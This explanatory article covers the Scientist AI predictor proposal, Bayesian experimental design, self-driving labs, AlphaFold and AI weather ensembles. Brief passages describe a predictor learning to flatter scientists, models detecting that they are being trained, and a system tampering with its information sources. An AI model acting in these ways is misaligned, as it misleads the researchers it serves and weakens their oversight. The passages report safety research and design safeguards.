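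The explainer only chooses which statements to consider, and the predictor supplies all the probabilities. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer (which they call the generator) therefore doesn't need to be neutral, because the predictor can give a misleading argument a low probability. This seems right for false statements, but the predictor can't account for a relevant statement that the explainer never suggests. Such omissions matter because the predictor will be imperfect, which is also the reason for having an explainer. A perfectly consistent predictor would give the same answer when averaging over any set of statements.

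During training, the explainer must also include "X is true" among the possible explanations whenever a record says that somebody claimed X. The predictor then has to estimate whether each claim in the dataset is true, including claims in fields with few measurements.

### Consequence invariance

A predictor that earned rewards when scientists liked its answers might learn to tell them that their favourite theories are right. The design rules out such training by requiring consequence invariance, which means that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers cause in the world. This requirement covers the training objective, how the network updates and the choice between saved versions of the network.

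The predictor can still answer questions about consequences, including those of its own answers. Its developers can record what happened after it gave an answer and add this to a larger dataset for a later training run, but they can't use the record to reward the current predictor or to choose whichever version had the best results in use. A laboratory could still run a prospective test to decide whether to trust the predictor.

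Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, using symmetry. Suppose someone will toss a fair coin after the predictor goes into use, and nothing in the past data favours heads or tails. If two predictors are identical except that heads and tails are swapped throughout their answers, consequence-invariant training must treat them the same way. A reward for bringing about heads would break this symmetry by favouring one of them.

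They prove that the exact posterior has this symmetry. A partly trained network generally won't, since its mistakes can be lopsided, so they apply the requirement to the training process. They admit that the requirement is difficult to verify from a system's behaviour, and that how the mathematical definition relates to the plain rule needs more work. Consequence invariance also doesn't make a predictor accurate, since a tool that gave every statement a 50% chance would satisfy it.

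### What changed from the 2025 design

The group's 2025 proposal also aimed at a posterior but divided the work differently. A theory generator would produce causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine would answer questions by averaging over those theories. The inference machine would learn largely from synthetic examples that the theories generated, so it could keep improving with more computing power even when real data ran out.

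The group planned to build on GFlowNets, networks that learn to produce each candidate with a probability proportional to its score. In the example with two theories, the score would be the prior multiplied by the fit to the data. A GFlowNet would produce theory 1 in 20% of its outputs and theory 2 in 80%, whereas a network that had learned to maximise the score would produce only theory 2. The group acknowledged in its 2025 proposal that researchers had tried these methods only on narrow theories, short enough to be handled by networks much smaller than the leading AI models.

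In the 2026 design, one predictor assigns probabilities to statements of every kind, and the explainer suggests which ones to consider. Theories are still part of the mathematics that defines the posterior. GFlowNets are no longer required, and developers could use any method that is consequence-invariant and has the posterior as its only optimum. This makes the argument more general, but the paper gives less guidance than its predecessor on how to build the system.

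### The argument for accuracy

Bengio and colleagues argue in four steps, which they label A1 to A4, that this training would make the predictor accurate and honest.

1. A1: Contextualization gives the predictor a well-defined problem. Two people can contradict each other, but the records that each of them spoke are both true, so the dataset doesn't contradict itself.
2. A2: Treating the truth of each claim as an unknown favours explaining text over imitating it. One fact, such as a compound being toxic, can explain warnings from many sources, so the predictor gains by learning about the fact.
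3. A3: With enough computing power, the predictor's probabilities approach the posterior.
4. A4: Confident answers that the evidence doesn't support become extremely rare. An example would be an answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90%.

A3 and A4 depend heavily on the assumption that training brings the predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions people will ask. A4 then follows in a few lines. An answer above 95% when the posterior is below 90% is an error of more than five percentage points, so if errors that large are rare, this kind of unsupported confidence is rare too. The proof is sound, but it doesn't show that any real training method would get that close. It also allows for overconfidence on unusual questions, which scientists often ask.

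The argument is about matching the posterior, which can differ from the real probability. If the event in the earlier example really has a 20% chance, because of a theory that nobody has considered, a perfectly trained predictor will still output 58%, and that answer will count as honest. A laboratory would therefore have to compare the predictions with outcomes.

A philosopher might object to A1 because the truth of some claims, such as moral ones, is in dispute. The Scientist AI proposal replies that everyone can agree on who said what, and that its accuracy argument covers only claims that are definitely true or false.

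### Do the assumptions hold?

One requirement is that the candidate theories include a correct model of the world. The proposal allows theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which is enough to express every known scientific model. This is a good reason to think the correct theory can be expressed, but that theory could still have almost no influence on the answer. Suppose each extra bit of length halves a theory's prior probability, and the correct model is 1,000 bits longer than a rough approximation. If each observation is twice as probable under the correct model, the two become equally likely only after 1,000 observations. In a field with 200 observations, the predictor would rely almost entirely on the approximation. This might do little harm for familiar cases, but could be seriously misleading for new ones.

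The data must also be informative, meaning that a growing dataset should eventually reveal everything about the correct model that observation could reveal. Real datasets contain only what people happened to measure. If these measurements don't distinguish between two theories, as in the blood-pressure trial described earlier, the prior will determine their relative probabilities however many readings there are, and an honest predictor should at least report that the question is open. The paper acknowledges that its guarantees apply only in the limit of unlimited data and computing power, and it doesn't cover corrections for finite data.

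The assumption about factual statements is the hardest to defend. If doctors have recommended a treatment for decades but nobody has tested it in a trial, the dataset will contain many records of them recommending it. "The treatment works" would explain these records, but so would "medical schools teach that the treatment works". The explainer has to suggest that the treatment works, so the predictor will give this statement a probability, but it might interpret the statement as a claim about medical opinion rather than about patients.

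The proposal's answer is that everything else a statement has to fit constrains its meaning. "The treatment works" should agree with paraphrases and translations, conflict with its negation, and fit measurements of how the body and similar drugs behave. In fields with good measurements, the predictor can learn that expert opinion and truth sometimes differ. A single meaning that works across all fields is simpler than a special meaning for untested treatments, so the preference for short explanations should favour the single meaning. According to the proposal, where the connection to measurements is weak, the predictor should be uncertain or the system should decline to answer.

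This is plausible, but it is a prediction about what a network will learn, and the proposal describes it as a premise to test. The proposal suggests asking about the same claim both as a fact and as something a person said, then checking whether the answers differ when they should. It also suggests testing fields where the training data consist mostly of claims. In medicine, a particularly demanding test would be to train the predictor on what doctors said about a treatment before its first large trial, withhold the trial, and then ask whether the treatment works. Treatments that doctors trusted but trials later showed to be useless would be the most informative, because a predictor that had learned only medical opinion would get them wrong.

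The last assumption is that there will be enough computing power. The authors reply that the explainer reduces errors, and that users can leave a safety margin for the errors that remain. For example, if the predictor is always within three percentage points of the posterior, an answer below 7% guarantees that the posterior is below 10%. But setting this margin requires knowing the size of the error, and they leave measuring it to future work. They also argue that contextualized data retain all the information in the original text, so a predictor could in principle match an ordinary language model trained with the same data and computing power, but they haven't verified this.

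### What LawZero has built and measured

The 2026 paper, which LawZero announced in July as a mathematical framework, is a theoretical argument and contains no experiments. It doesn't present a trained predictor, a calibration score or a comparison with a language model.

Fornasiere and colleagues write that LawZero is evaluating each component at increasing scales, but they don't give results from those evaluations. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* said researchers were still building the system.

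An experimental study published on LawZero's *Research* page tested whether ordinary language models could identify disturbances to their own internal activity. While a model processed one sentence, the researchers either switched off some of its activations or added random noise, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, identified the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. This matters for safety because developers use similar disturbances in training, so a model might be able to detect that it is being trained. The study didn't test Scientist AI or whether contextualization or the new training objective improves predictions.

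When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, he planned to start with open-source models and show that the method works. According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, he hoped this would persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading systems. The full predictor would be trained from scratch, but Bengio and colleagues say that retraining an existing language model on contextualized data with the new objective could provide evidence about the method's accuracy and safety. For a fair comparison, developers could give a second copy of the same model ordinary training on the original text, then score both copies on questions whose answers appeared in neither dataset.

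## How can a system that only predicts help choose experiments?

As in the blood-pressure example, a predictor can help researchers choose experiments by showing where competing theories imply different results. Statisticians call this Bayesian experimental design, and they usually measure an experiment's value by its expected information gain.

### Information gain

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a yes-or-no question where yes has probability $p$, it is

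$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits when $p$ is 90% or 10%, and zero when the answer is certain. An experiment's information gain is the amount by which its result reduces the entropy of the theories. Nobody knows the result in advance, so researchers average over the possible results. Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, give the formula for an experiment $\xi$ with result $y$ and theories $\theta$:

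$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta,\,y}\left[\log_2 \frac{p(y \mid \theta, \xi)}{p(y \mid \xi)}\right].$$

This quantity is the mutual information between theory and result. It is symmetric, so it also equals the amount by which knowing the right theory would reduce uncertainty about the result. This form is usually easier to calculate.

Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90% chance of success under theory 1 and 10% under theory 2. The overall chance of success is then 50%, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit. If researchers knew which theory was right, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The expected information gain is the difference, 0.53 bits. For an experiment with a 60% chance of success under theory 1 and 50% under theory 2, the same calculation gives 0.9928 − 0.9855, or about 0.007 bits.

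| Success under theory 1 | Success under theory 2 | Expected information gain | Probability of theory 1 after a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.53 bits | 90% |
| 60% | 50% | 0.007 bits | 55% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits | 50% |

A laboratory would have to run the second experiment more than 70 times to learn as much as it would expect to learn from one run of the first. The third experiment has the same overall chance of success as the first, but its result is pure noise and provides no evidence about the theories. Choosing the experiment with the least predictable result can therefore be a mistake.

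These figures are reliable only if the probabilities used to calculate them are accurate. If a predictor gives 90% and 10% when the theories actually imply 60% and 50%, the laboratory will pay for an experiment that barely distinguishes between the theories.

### How Scientist AI would propose experiments

With two theories and three experiments, a researcher needs only six probabilities. Real research can involve far too many theories and experiments to list. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the basic way to estimate information gain is to simulate many results and, for each one, run a second simulation that averages over the theories. For most problems, halving this method's typical error takes about eight times as much computing, compared with four times for an ordinary simulated average.

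In their 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate the information gain directly. Scientist AI would generate the training examples in three steps:

1. It picks a candidate experiment, using an early version of the experiment generator that tries a wide variety.
2. It draws a relevant theory from the posterior, so that more probable theories come up more often.
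3. It draws a result, using the probabilities that each result would have if that theory were true and somebody ran the experiment.

The system then calculates the logarithm in the formula above for each example. In the 90% and 10% experiment, nine examples in ten have the result that the drawn theory makes likely, and their logarithm is 0.85. For the remaining examples it is −2.32. The network's only input is the description of the experiment, so its best prediction is the average, 0.53 bits.

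The group would use these estimates to train the experiment generator, a GFlowNet with expected information gain as its score, so researchers would get a varied list of experiments instead of the same favourite every time. Scientist AI would also guard against dangerous or unethical experiments. People would still choose which experiments to run and do the lab work. The proposal describes this procedure but doesn't test it.

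### Learning or finding the best option

Many laboratories care more about finding the strongest material or the reaction with the highest yield than about which theory is right. They often use Bayesian optimisation, in which a model predicts the outcome of each untested option and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. A rule then uses both to choose what to test next.

Suppose a chemist's best reaction so far yields 70%, and she has three untested ones.

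| Reaction | Possible yields | Expected improvement on 70% | Information about its yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 72% for certain | 2 points | 0 bits |
| B | 90% with a 20% chance, otherwise 50% | 4 points | 0.72 bits |
| C | 50% or 10%, equally likely | 0 points | 1 bit |

A common rule is to choose the option with the largest expected improvement, which is B, even though its average yield is only 58%. Someone who wanted to learn as much as possible about the yields would choose C, which can't beat the current best.

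Rainforth and colleagues treat Bayesian optimisation as a special case of experimental design, and note that researchers can calculate information gain for almost any quantity, including the location of the optimum. If the chemist wants to know which reaction is best, she learns nothing from testing C, and B is again the right choice. She therefore has to decide what she wants to know before she can use a predictor to find the most informative experiment.

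### Cost, noise and batches

An informative experiment may still not be worth its cost or risk. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a formula for choosing the next experiment that adds its expected usefulness to its information gain, then subtracts its cost and risk. Information gain, cost and risk each have a weight, so somebody has to decide how much money one bit of information is worth.

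Suppose the experiment that gives 0.53 bits costs $10,000. A noisier version costs $1,000 and has a 70% chance of success under theory 1 and 30% under theory 2, which gives 0.12 bits. Ten noisy runs cost the same as one precise run and give about 0.68 bits in total. The total is less than ten times 0.12 because the later runs partly repeat what the earlier ones showed, but the ten runs are still the better purchase. This assumes that the errors are independent. If a badly calibrated instrument distorts all ten runs in the same way, repeating the experiment won't help much.

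Laboratories also often run experiments in batches. *Efficient discovery of responses of proteins to compounds using active learning* recommends larger batches when setup is expensive, and smaller ones when setup is cheap and the experiments are quick. If each round takes a day, 576 experiments take six days in batches of 96 but more than a year and a half one at a time. However, no experiment in a batch can be chosen using the results of the others. The algorithm also needs to score the batch as a whole, because the 96 experiments with the highest individual scores may include many near-copies. BATCHIE, a system for testing drug combinations that Tosh, Tec and colleagues describe in *A Bayesian active learning platform for scalable combination drug screens*, designs each batch to be as informative as possible given the results so far.

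Some experiments also produce informative measurements before they finish. *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (2025) extends standard Bayesian optimisation to use them. This could matter most in fields such as biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, according to *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026).

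### How many experiments does this save?

Most of the measurements come from self-driving laboratories, where an algorithm selects experiments and automated equipment carries them out. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, reviewed how much these algorithms save. Their main measure is the acceleration factor:

$$\text{AF} = \frac{\text{experiments the reference method needs to reach a target}}{\text{experiments the algorithm needs to reach it}}.$$

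If random testing takes 120 experiments to find a good enough catalyst and the algorithm takes 20, the acceleration factor is 6. The median factor in the review was also 6, and the range was 1.3 to 100. The reduction in experiments tended to be larger when there were more variables to adjust.

The measured speed-up depends heavily on what the algorithm is compared with. Of the 33 acceleration factors that Adesiji and colleagues list, 19 use random search as the reference, and their median is 5, but few chemists choose their experiments at random. Only one of the 33 compares Bayesian optimisation with a person. The person needed 13 or 14 trials to find the best temperature in a simulated synthesis and the algorithm needed 10, a factor of 1.3. This was an easy problem with one variable, so the result probably understates the benefit on harder ones.

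The review also describes a larger contest between 50 expert chemists and an algorithm, using reaction yields from earlier experiments. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments. By the fifteenth experiment, the algorithm had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. The chemists' knowledge seems to have given them a better start, so it may help to let chemists choose the first few experiments.

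The factor also depends on the target. In one study of the toughness of 3D structures, it was 18 when the target was the best result from a grid of evenly spaced tests, but 56 when the target was the best result the algorithm found within its time budget. Most of the comparisons also reused old data or ran simulations instead of new experiments. Of the 111 self-driving laboratory studies that the reviewers found, only about 40% included a direct performance comparison. If researchers are more likely to report a comparison when it goes well, the median is too high.

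An acceleration factor counts experiments, which are only part of a project. If experiments take up six months of a 12-month project, running one-sixth as many shortens the project to seven months.

In *Highly parallel optimisation of chemical reactions through automation and machine intelligence*, Sin, Chau and colleagues (2025) tested Bayesian optimisation by using it to choose reactions that nobody had run yet. They wanted a Suzuki reaction, a standard way of joining two molecules, to work with nickel instead of the more expensive palladium. Chemists first listed plausible ingredients and temperatures, and software removed unsafe and impractical combinations, leaving 88,000. The first plate of 96 reactions sampled widely from these. A model then predicted the outcome of every combination, with its uncertainty, and the algorithm used these predictions to choose each later plate. The equipment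 limited the number of temperatures per plate, so the researchers allowed two.

The algorithm found conditions with a yield of 76% and a selectivity of 92%, while none of the conditions on two plates designed by chemists were successful. Sin and colleagues also used the method on two reactions for making drug ingredients. For each reaction, they found several sets of conditions with yield and selectivity above 95%. In one case, the method led to a better industrial process in four weeks, whereas an earlier development campaign had taken six months.

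This is better evidence than a replay of old data, but the six-month campaign used for comparison came earlier, so the later team may have benefited from what the earlier one had learned. The nickel result comes from a single difficult reaction.

Nearly all of this evidence is about optimisation with specialised models. It supports the claim that predictions can reduce the number of experiments a laboratory needs when it has a measurable target and a list of options. No one yet knows whether a general predictor could save as many experiments when researchers are choosing between theories.

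### When every theory is wrong

Information gain measures how well an experiment separates the theories under consideration. If all of those theories are wrong, a laboratory can become very confident in one of them by running experiments that score highly on this measure.

The earlier experiment had a 90% chance of success under theory 1 and 10% under theory 2. If the true chance is 60%, both theories are false, but a laboratory might run the experiment 20 times and get 12 successes. Each success multiplies the odds of theory 1 by nine and each failure divides them by nine, so the four extra successes raise the odds from even to $9^4$, or 6,561 to 1. The laboratory is then 99.98% sure of a false theory. The expected information gain from another run has also fallen from 0.53 bits to about 0.0004, so a laboratory following the method would move on to other experiments.

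If theory 1 were true, 12 or fewer successes in 20 runs would happen only about four times in 10,000, which is a sign that theory 1 may be wrong. But Bayes' rule only compares the theories it is given, and theory 2 fits the results even worse, so theory 1 still comes out ahead. Somebody has to check separately whether the winning theory fits the data.

In other cases, the chosen experiments never reveal that the model is wrong. Rainforth and colleagues point out that if a model assumes a straight-line relationship, the experiments with the highest information gain about the line are always at the extremes. Suppose a drug's effect is 10 at the lowest dose, 50 at a middle dose and 12 at the highest. A laboratory that assumes a straight line will test only the lowest and highest doses, and will predict an effect of 11 in the middle. It won't discover the peak, however often it repeats those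 two tests.

A simple precaution is to choose some experiments at random. If 5 of the laboratory's 50 tests used random doses, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of them fell in the middle third of the range. Statisticians have also proposed changes to the scoring. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) adds a score for experiments that are likely to expose a faulty model. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) proposes choosing the experiment that would be most informative in the worst case if the model were wrong by up to a set amount. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) changes how the model learns from data. Its method did about as well as the standard one when the model was right and tended to do better when the model was wrong.

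Scientist AI would consider a much wider range of theories, so it should be less likely to leave out the right one. But if the right theory starts with almost no weight because it is complicated, it would rarely appear in the experiment generator's training examples. The generator would then be unlikely to propose the experiments that could support it.

### Is choosing experiments already a form of agency?

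A system that selects experiments to reduce uncertainty resembles an agent whose goal is to gain information. Rainforth and colleagues show that choosing a series of experiments can be written as a reinforcement learning problem with information gain as the reward, and some researchers have trained systems this way.

Choosing experiments well can require planning several steps ahead. Suppose theory 1 implies that two genes are always both on or both off, theory 2 implies that exactly one is on, and each gene is on half the time under either theory. Measuring one gene gives no information about which theory is right, but measuring both settles the question. A method that plans only one measurement ahead would therefore assign no value to measuring either gene.

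Bengio and colleagues also use information gain as a reward when training their experiment generator. To address the worry about agency, they argue that this reward, like the rest of the training, never depends on what happens in a laboratory. They recognise that a system designing real experiments might try to tamper with its sources of information, so they propose excluding such tampering from the experiments it may consider and having it treat its own computations as outside the world it reasons about.

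In the 2026 version, Bengio and colleagues put any agency the system needs into separate code that people can audit. But their safety argument doesn't cover agentic systems that someone builds around the predictor.

This addresses the worry about training better than the worry about use. Research with an experiment generator works much like the loop that turns a predictor into an agent, except that people choose and run the experiments between questions. A self-driving laboratory could replace those people, and the laboratory and predictor together would then form an agent, even if nobody had changed the predictor.

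How much this matters depends on what the laboratory can do. An algorithm that picks from 88,000 combinations of approved ingredients has few ways to cause harm beyond wasting chemicals, but a general system that can write its own protocols has many more. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a wrong command to a physical laboratory can damage equipment or create a hazard. When a plate of 96 reactions takes a day to run, having a chemist approve each plate adds little delay, because she can review the next one in a few minutes, but it also provides little protection if she approves every plate without looking.

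## Where have specialised prediction tools already helped research?

The evidence on choosing experiments comes mostly from single laboratories and replays of old data. AlphaFold and AI weather models have a much larger record. AlphaFold has predicted the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and AI weather models now run every day alongside physics-based ones.

### From a protein's sequence to its shape

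A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which affects what the protein does and which drugs can bind to it. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from DNA, but measuring the shape is much harder. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) estimates that measuring a single structure costs around $100,000 or more and takes months or years. Fewer than 0.1% of known proteins have a measured structure.

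AlphaFold (here, the second version, released by Google DeepMind in July 2021) predicts the position of each atom in a protein from its amino acid sequence. Its main clue is that, as proteins evolve, a mutation in one amino acid often goes with a compensating mutation in another that touches it in the folded protein. AlphaFold therefore compares the sequence with those of related proteins in other organisms to find positions that change together, which are probably close together. It learned to turn these patterns into shapes by training on measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. According to *Present Impact of AlphaFold2 Revolution on Structural Biology*, 50 to 100 related sequences are usually enough for a reasonable prediction, and confidence drops where there are fewer.

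### Two measures of confidence

AlphaFold gives each amino acid (or "residue") in a protein a score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. The score estimates how well the predicted distances between that residue and its neighbours will match an experimental structure. AlphaFold's developers trained a separate part of the network to predict this score, using proteins with known structures. Biologists treat scores above 90 as very high confidence and scores below 50 as very low.

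pLDDT predicts another score, lDDT, which measures how closely a predicted structure matches the experimental one, so a pLDDT of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. Checking its calibration means comparing the two scores. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* compared them for 10,215 protein chains that the developers had held out, and reported that pLDDT was well calibrated.

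The score only covers local accuracy. If a protein has two compact parts, called domains, joined by a flexible link, AlphaFold might get the shape of each domain right but the angle between them wrong. Every residue in the domains could then score above 90 even though the protein's overall shape is wrong.

AlphaFold therefore reports a second measure, the predicted aligned error, for each pair of residues. It estimates how far out of place residue X would be if someone lined up the predicted and true structures at residue Y. The error is given in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and the bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long. If the predicted error is 1 Å within each domain but 20 Å between them, a biologist can rely on the predicted shape of each domain but not on how the domains are arranged. *The mechanism for polar localization of the type IVa pilus machine*, a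 study of how a bacterium positions some of its machinery, used the measure to check how reliable a predicted arrangement was.

### Checking predictions against experimental maps

Researchers usually test AlphaFold by comparing its predictions with models deposited in the Protein Data Bank. But a deposited model is an interpretation of an experiment, and some scientists suggested that AlphaFold might be more accurate where the two differed. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) tested this in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* by comparing both kinds of model with 102 density maps, which show where a protein's electrons are. The team made these maps from X-ray experiments on crystals, without using the deposited models.

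The deposited models had an average correlation of 0.86 with the maps, against 0.56 for the AlphaFold predictions. The team had used AlphaFold predictions in making the maps, so any bias should have favoured AlphaFold. Part of the gap came from large-scale distortion, since gently bending each prediction towards the deposited model raised the correlation to 0.67. The rest came from finer details.

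They also measured how far each residue's central carbon atom was from its position in the deposited model. For comparison, they did the same for pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystal forms.

| | Median difference | Share more than 2 Å apart |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, pLDDT above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| AlphaFold, pLDDT 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
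| AlphaFold, pLDDT below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein, two crystal forms | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is useful because errors grow steadily as it falls. Terwilliger and colleagues found that the errors were generally consistent with DeepMind's own estimates. But one in ten residues predicted with very high confidence was off by more than 2 Å, twice the rate for the pairs of experimental structures.

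How much these errors matter depends on the use. A biologist comparing distantly related proteins, which may differ by 2 or 3 Å anyway, can often ignore an error of 1 Å. Someone fitting a drug into a protein needs the whole binding site to be right. If a site had ten residues, each with an independent 10% chance of a large error, there would be a 65% chance of at least one. Errors tend to occur together, so the real figure is probably lower, but high confidence doesn't guarantee an accurate site. Of the 733 residues important enough for papers about these proteins to mention by name, 7% had predicted side chains (the parts that stick out from the main chain) that clearly conflicted with the maps, the same share as for all residues.

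Terwilliger and colleagues call the predictions "exceptionally useful hypotheses" because AlphaFold doesn't account for everything that affects a protein's shape, such as attached drugs or metal ions and the acidity of the surroundings. A prediction can suggest how a protein works and what an experiment should find, but researchers still have to confirm the details. The 102 proteins were also relatively favourable cases. AlphaFold gave 86% of their residues a score above 90, compared with 36% across all human proteins, although many of the low-scoring human regions probably have no fixed shape to predict.

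### How a prediction helps solve a crystal structure

Crystallographers have found a use for AlphaFold that tolerates its errors. When they shine X-rays through a protein crystal, the detector records a pattern of spots. It captures the brightness of each spot but loses the phase, which describes how the waves line up, and without the phases nobody can calculate a density map. The most common solution is molecular replacement, which borrows phases from a similar structure:

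1. A program tries the similar structure in different positions and orientations until the pattern it would produce resembles the measured one.
2. The program calculates phases from that structure and combines them with the measured brightness to produce a first density map.
3. The researchers, or their software, correct the model where it doesn't fit the map, calculate a better map and repeat.

Before AlphaFold, determining a protein's crystal structure by molecular replacement required a measured structure of a related protein, usually one that shared at least 30% of the sequence. Now researchers can start from a prediction. *AlphaFold two years on* cites cases where a prediction worked after every starting model from the Protein Data Bank had failed. The software in *Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* automatically alternates between prediction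 and model building.

The prediction only has to be good enough to get the process started, because the measured data then expose many of its mistakes.

Hill and Stein found that crystallographers quickly began using AlphaFold predictions as starting models for molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, they used molecular replacement about 40 percentage points less often for proteins without a close relative whose structure had been measured than for other proteins. By early 2024, the gap was under ten points. By then, AlphaFold predictions were the starting point for more than half of the structures in the first group that were solved by molecular replacement and had a recorded starting model.

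### Has AlphaFold increased research output?

The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, has tried to measure AlphaFold's effect on research. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tracked researchers before and after they first cited AlphaFold or work building on it, and compared the change with that of other structural biologists matched on location, field, and earlier publications and citations. The AlphaFold group's submissions of experimental structures rose by 45.3% relative to the comparison group, and the figure for whole laboratories was 26.8%. The relative increase in published papers was much smaller, at 2.5% for researchers and 5.1% for laboratories.

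People who adopt new tools may be more productive anyway, so Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also looked at researchers who cited other leading methods in structural biology. They mostly found no comparable increase, which makes a general difference between early adopters and everyone else a less likely explanation. But a crystallographer who already has good crystals has a particular reason to use AlphaFold, and she would probably have submitted a structure without it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson can't rule this out and don't claim to have shown cause and effect. They also counted researchers as continuing users once those researchers had cited AlphaFold.

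Google DeepMind supported the study financially, and some of its staff appear to have commented on it, but the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of the methods and the report. Google DeepMind (2025) describes the study as an independent analysis suggesting that researchers who use AlphaFold "see an increase of over 40%" in novel structures. A reader could easily take this to mean that AlphaFold caused the increase.

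In a working paper that has not yet been peer reviewed, Hill and Stein found that the total number of new experimental structures barely changed after AlphaFold's release. The two results can both be right. If AlphaFold users had produced a tenth of all structures and then increased their output by 45%, the total would have risen by only 4.5%. Or the most active researchers may have adopted AlphaFold while others produced fewer structures. Either way, the flat total means AlphaFold has not yet replaced experiments on a large scale or noticeably increased their number.

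AlphaFold's effect on biology outside structural research seems clearer. About 8% of the proteins in Hill and Stein's main dataset already had a measured structure when AlphaFold arrived, so its predictions added little to what biologists knew about them. The other 92% gained a predicted structure almost at once. Excluding structural work, research on these newly predicted proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on the first group. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and papers about the newly predicted proteins were more likely to cite AlphaFold. Some of the relative rise could come from researchers switching between proteins, so it doesn't show that biology as a whole sped up by that much.

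AlphaFold helped the biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory study how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold supplied the structure of a little-known sperm protein, Tmem81, which led the team to suspect that it joined two other proteins to form a complex that recognises Bouncer. Further experiments supported the idea.

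Hill and Stein found no similar shift in early drug research. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to each protein, and saw no significant increase for proteins with newly predicted structures, although the estimates were imprecise. They suggest that biologists first have to find out what these proteins do and whether they matter in disease. If so, the lack of structures held back some basic research but was not the first obstacle for drug developers.

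### Forecasting many possible futures

Physics-based weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes and calculate how the wind, temperature and moisture in each will change. Small errors in the starting conditions grow, so forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. If 15 of 50 forecasts show rain tomorrow, the ensemble gives a 30% chance of rain.

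AI models learn how weather develops from past examples instead of from equations. Most of these examples come from reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines old observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps. Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet (2023), in *GenCast*, describe a Google DeepMind model trained on decades of such data. GenCast makes a forecast in three stages:

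1. It takes the state of the global atmosphere now and 12 hours ago.
2. It starts with random noise and removes it in small steps until it has a plausible state for 12 hours ahead.
3. It feeds that state back in and repeats the process, 30 times in all for a 15-day forecast.

Different noise gives a different forecast, so repeating the whole process produces an ensemble. Each forecast covers more than 80 variables and takes about eight minutes.

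The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation that runs one of the world's leading physics-based ensembles, took a different approach with its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). During training, the network produces several forecasts of the same weather, and the developers adjust it to improve the score of the whole set. *AIFS-CRPS* (2024) explains that this score is a version of the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, the same extension of the Brier score as in the example of European summer temperatures. For an ensemble of $M$ forecasts $x_i$ and an outcome $y$, the basic version is

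$$\text{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i - y| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|.$$

The first term is the average distance between the forecasts and the outcome. The second improves the score when the forecasts are more spread out. For example, we can compare three ensembles of two forecasts each when the actual temperature is 20°C.

| Forecasts | Average error | Credit for spread | CRPS (lower is better) |
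|---|---|---|---|
| 18°C and 18°C | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 18°C and 22°C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 15°C and 25°C | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The first ensemble is overconfident and the third is too vague. As with the Brier score, exaggeration doesn't pay.

Forecasters usually calculate this score separately for each place and variable, so it can miss errors in how places vary together. An ensemble might give the right chance of calm weather at each of ten wind farms but badly underestimate the chance that all ten are calm at once. GenCast generates a global map at each step, which should help it avoid such errors. Price and colleagues report that it predicted wind power production better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

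### How the AI ensembles compare with physics

Price and colleagues compared GenCast with that ensemble on 1,320 targets, and GenCast was more accurate on 97.4% of them. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) explains that the GenCast team scored its own model against reanalysis but scored ECMWF's ensemble against the starting conditions of ECMWF's high-resolution forecasts. This avoids penalising either system for differences between the two records, but both records rely partly on physics-based models to fill gaps in the observations. By June 2025, GenCast's forecasts were available to the public under the name WeatherNext Gen.

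ECMWF put a single-forecast version of AIFS into operation on 25 February 2025 and the ensemble version, AIFS ENS, on 1 July. ECMWF (2025) announced that AIFS ENS would produce 51 forecasts at a time and run beside the physics-based ensemble, so users can compare the two on the same days.

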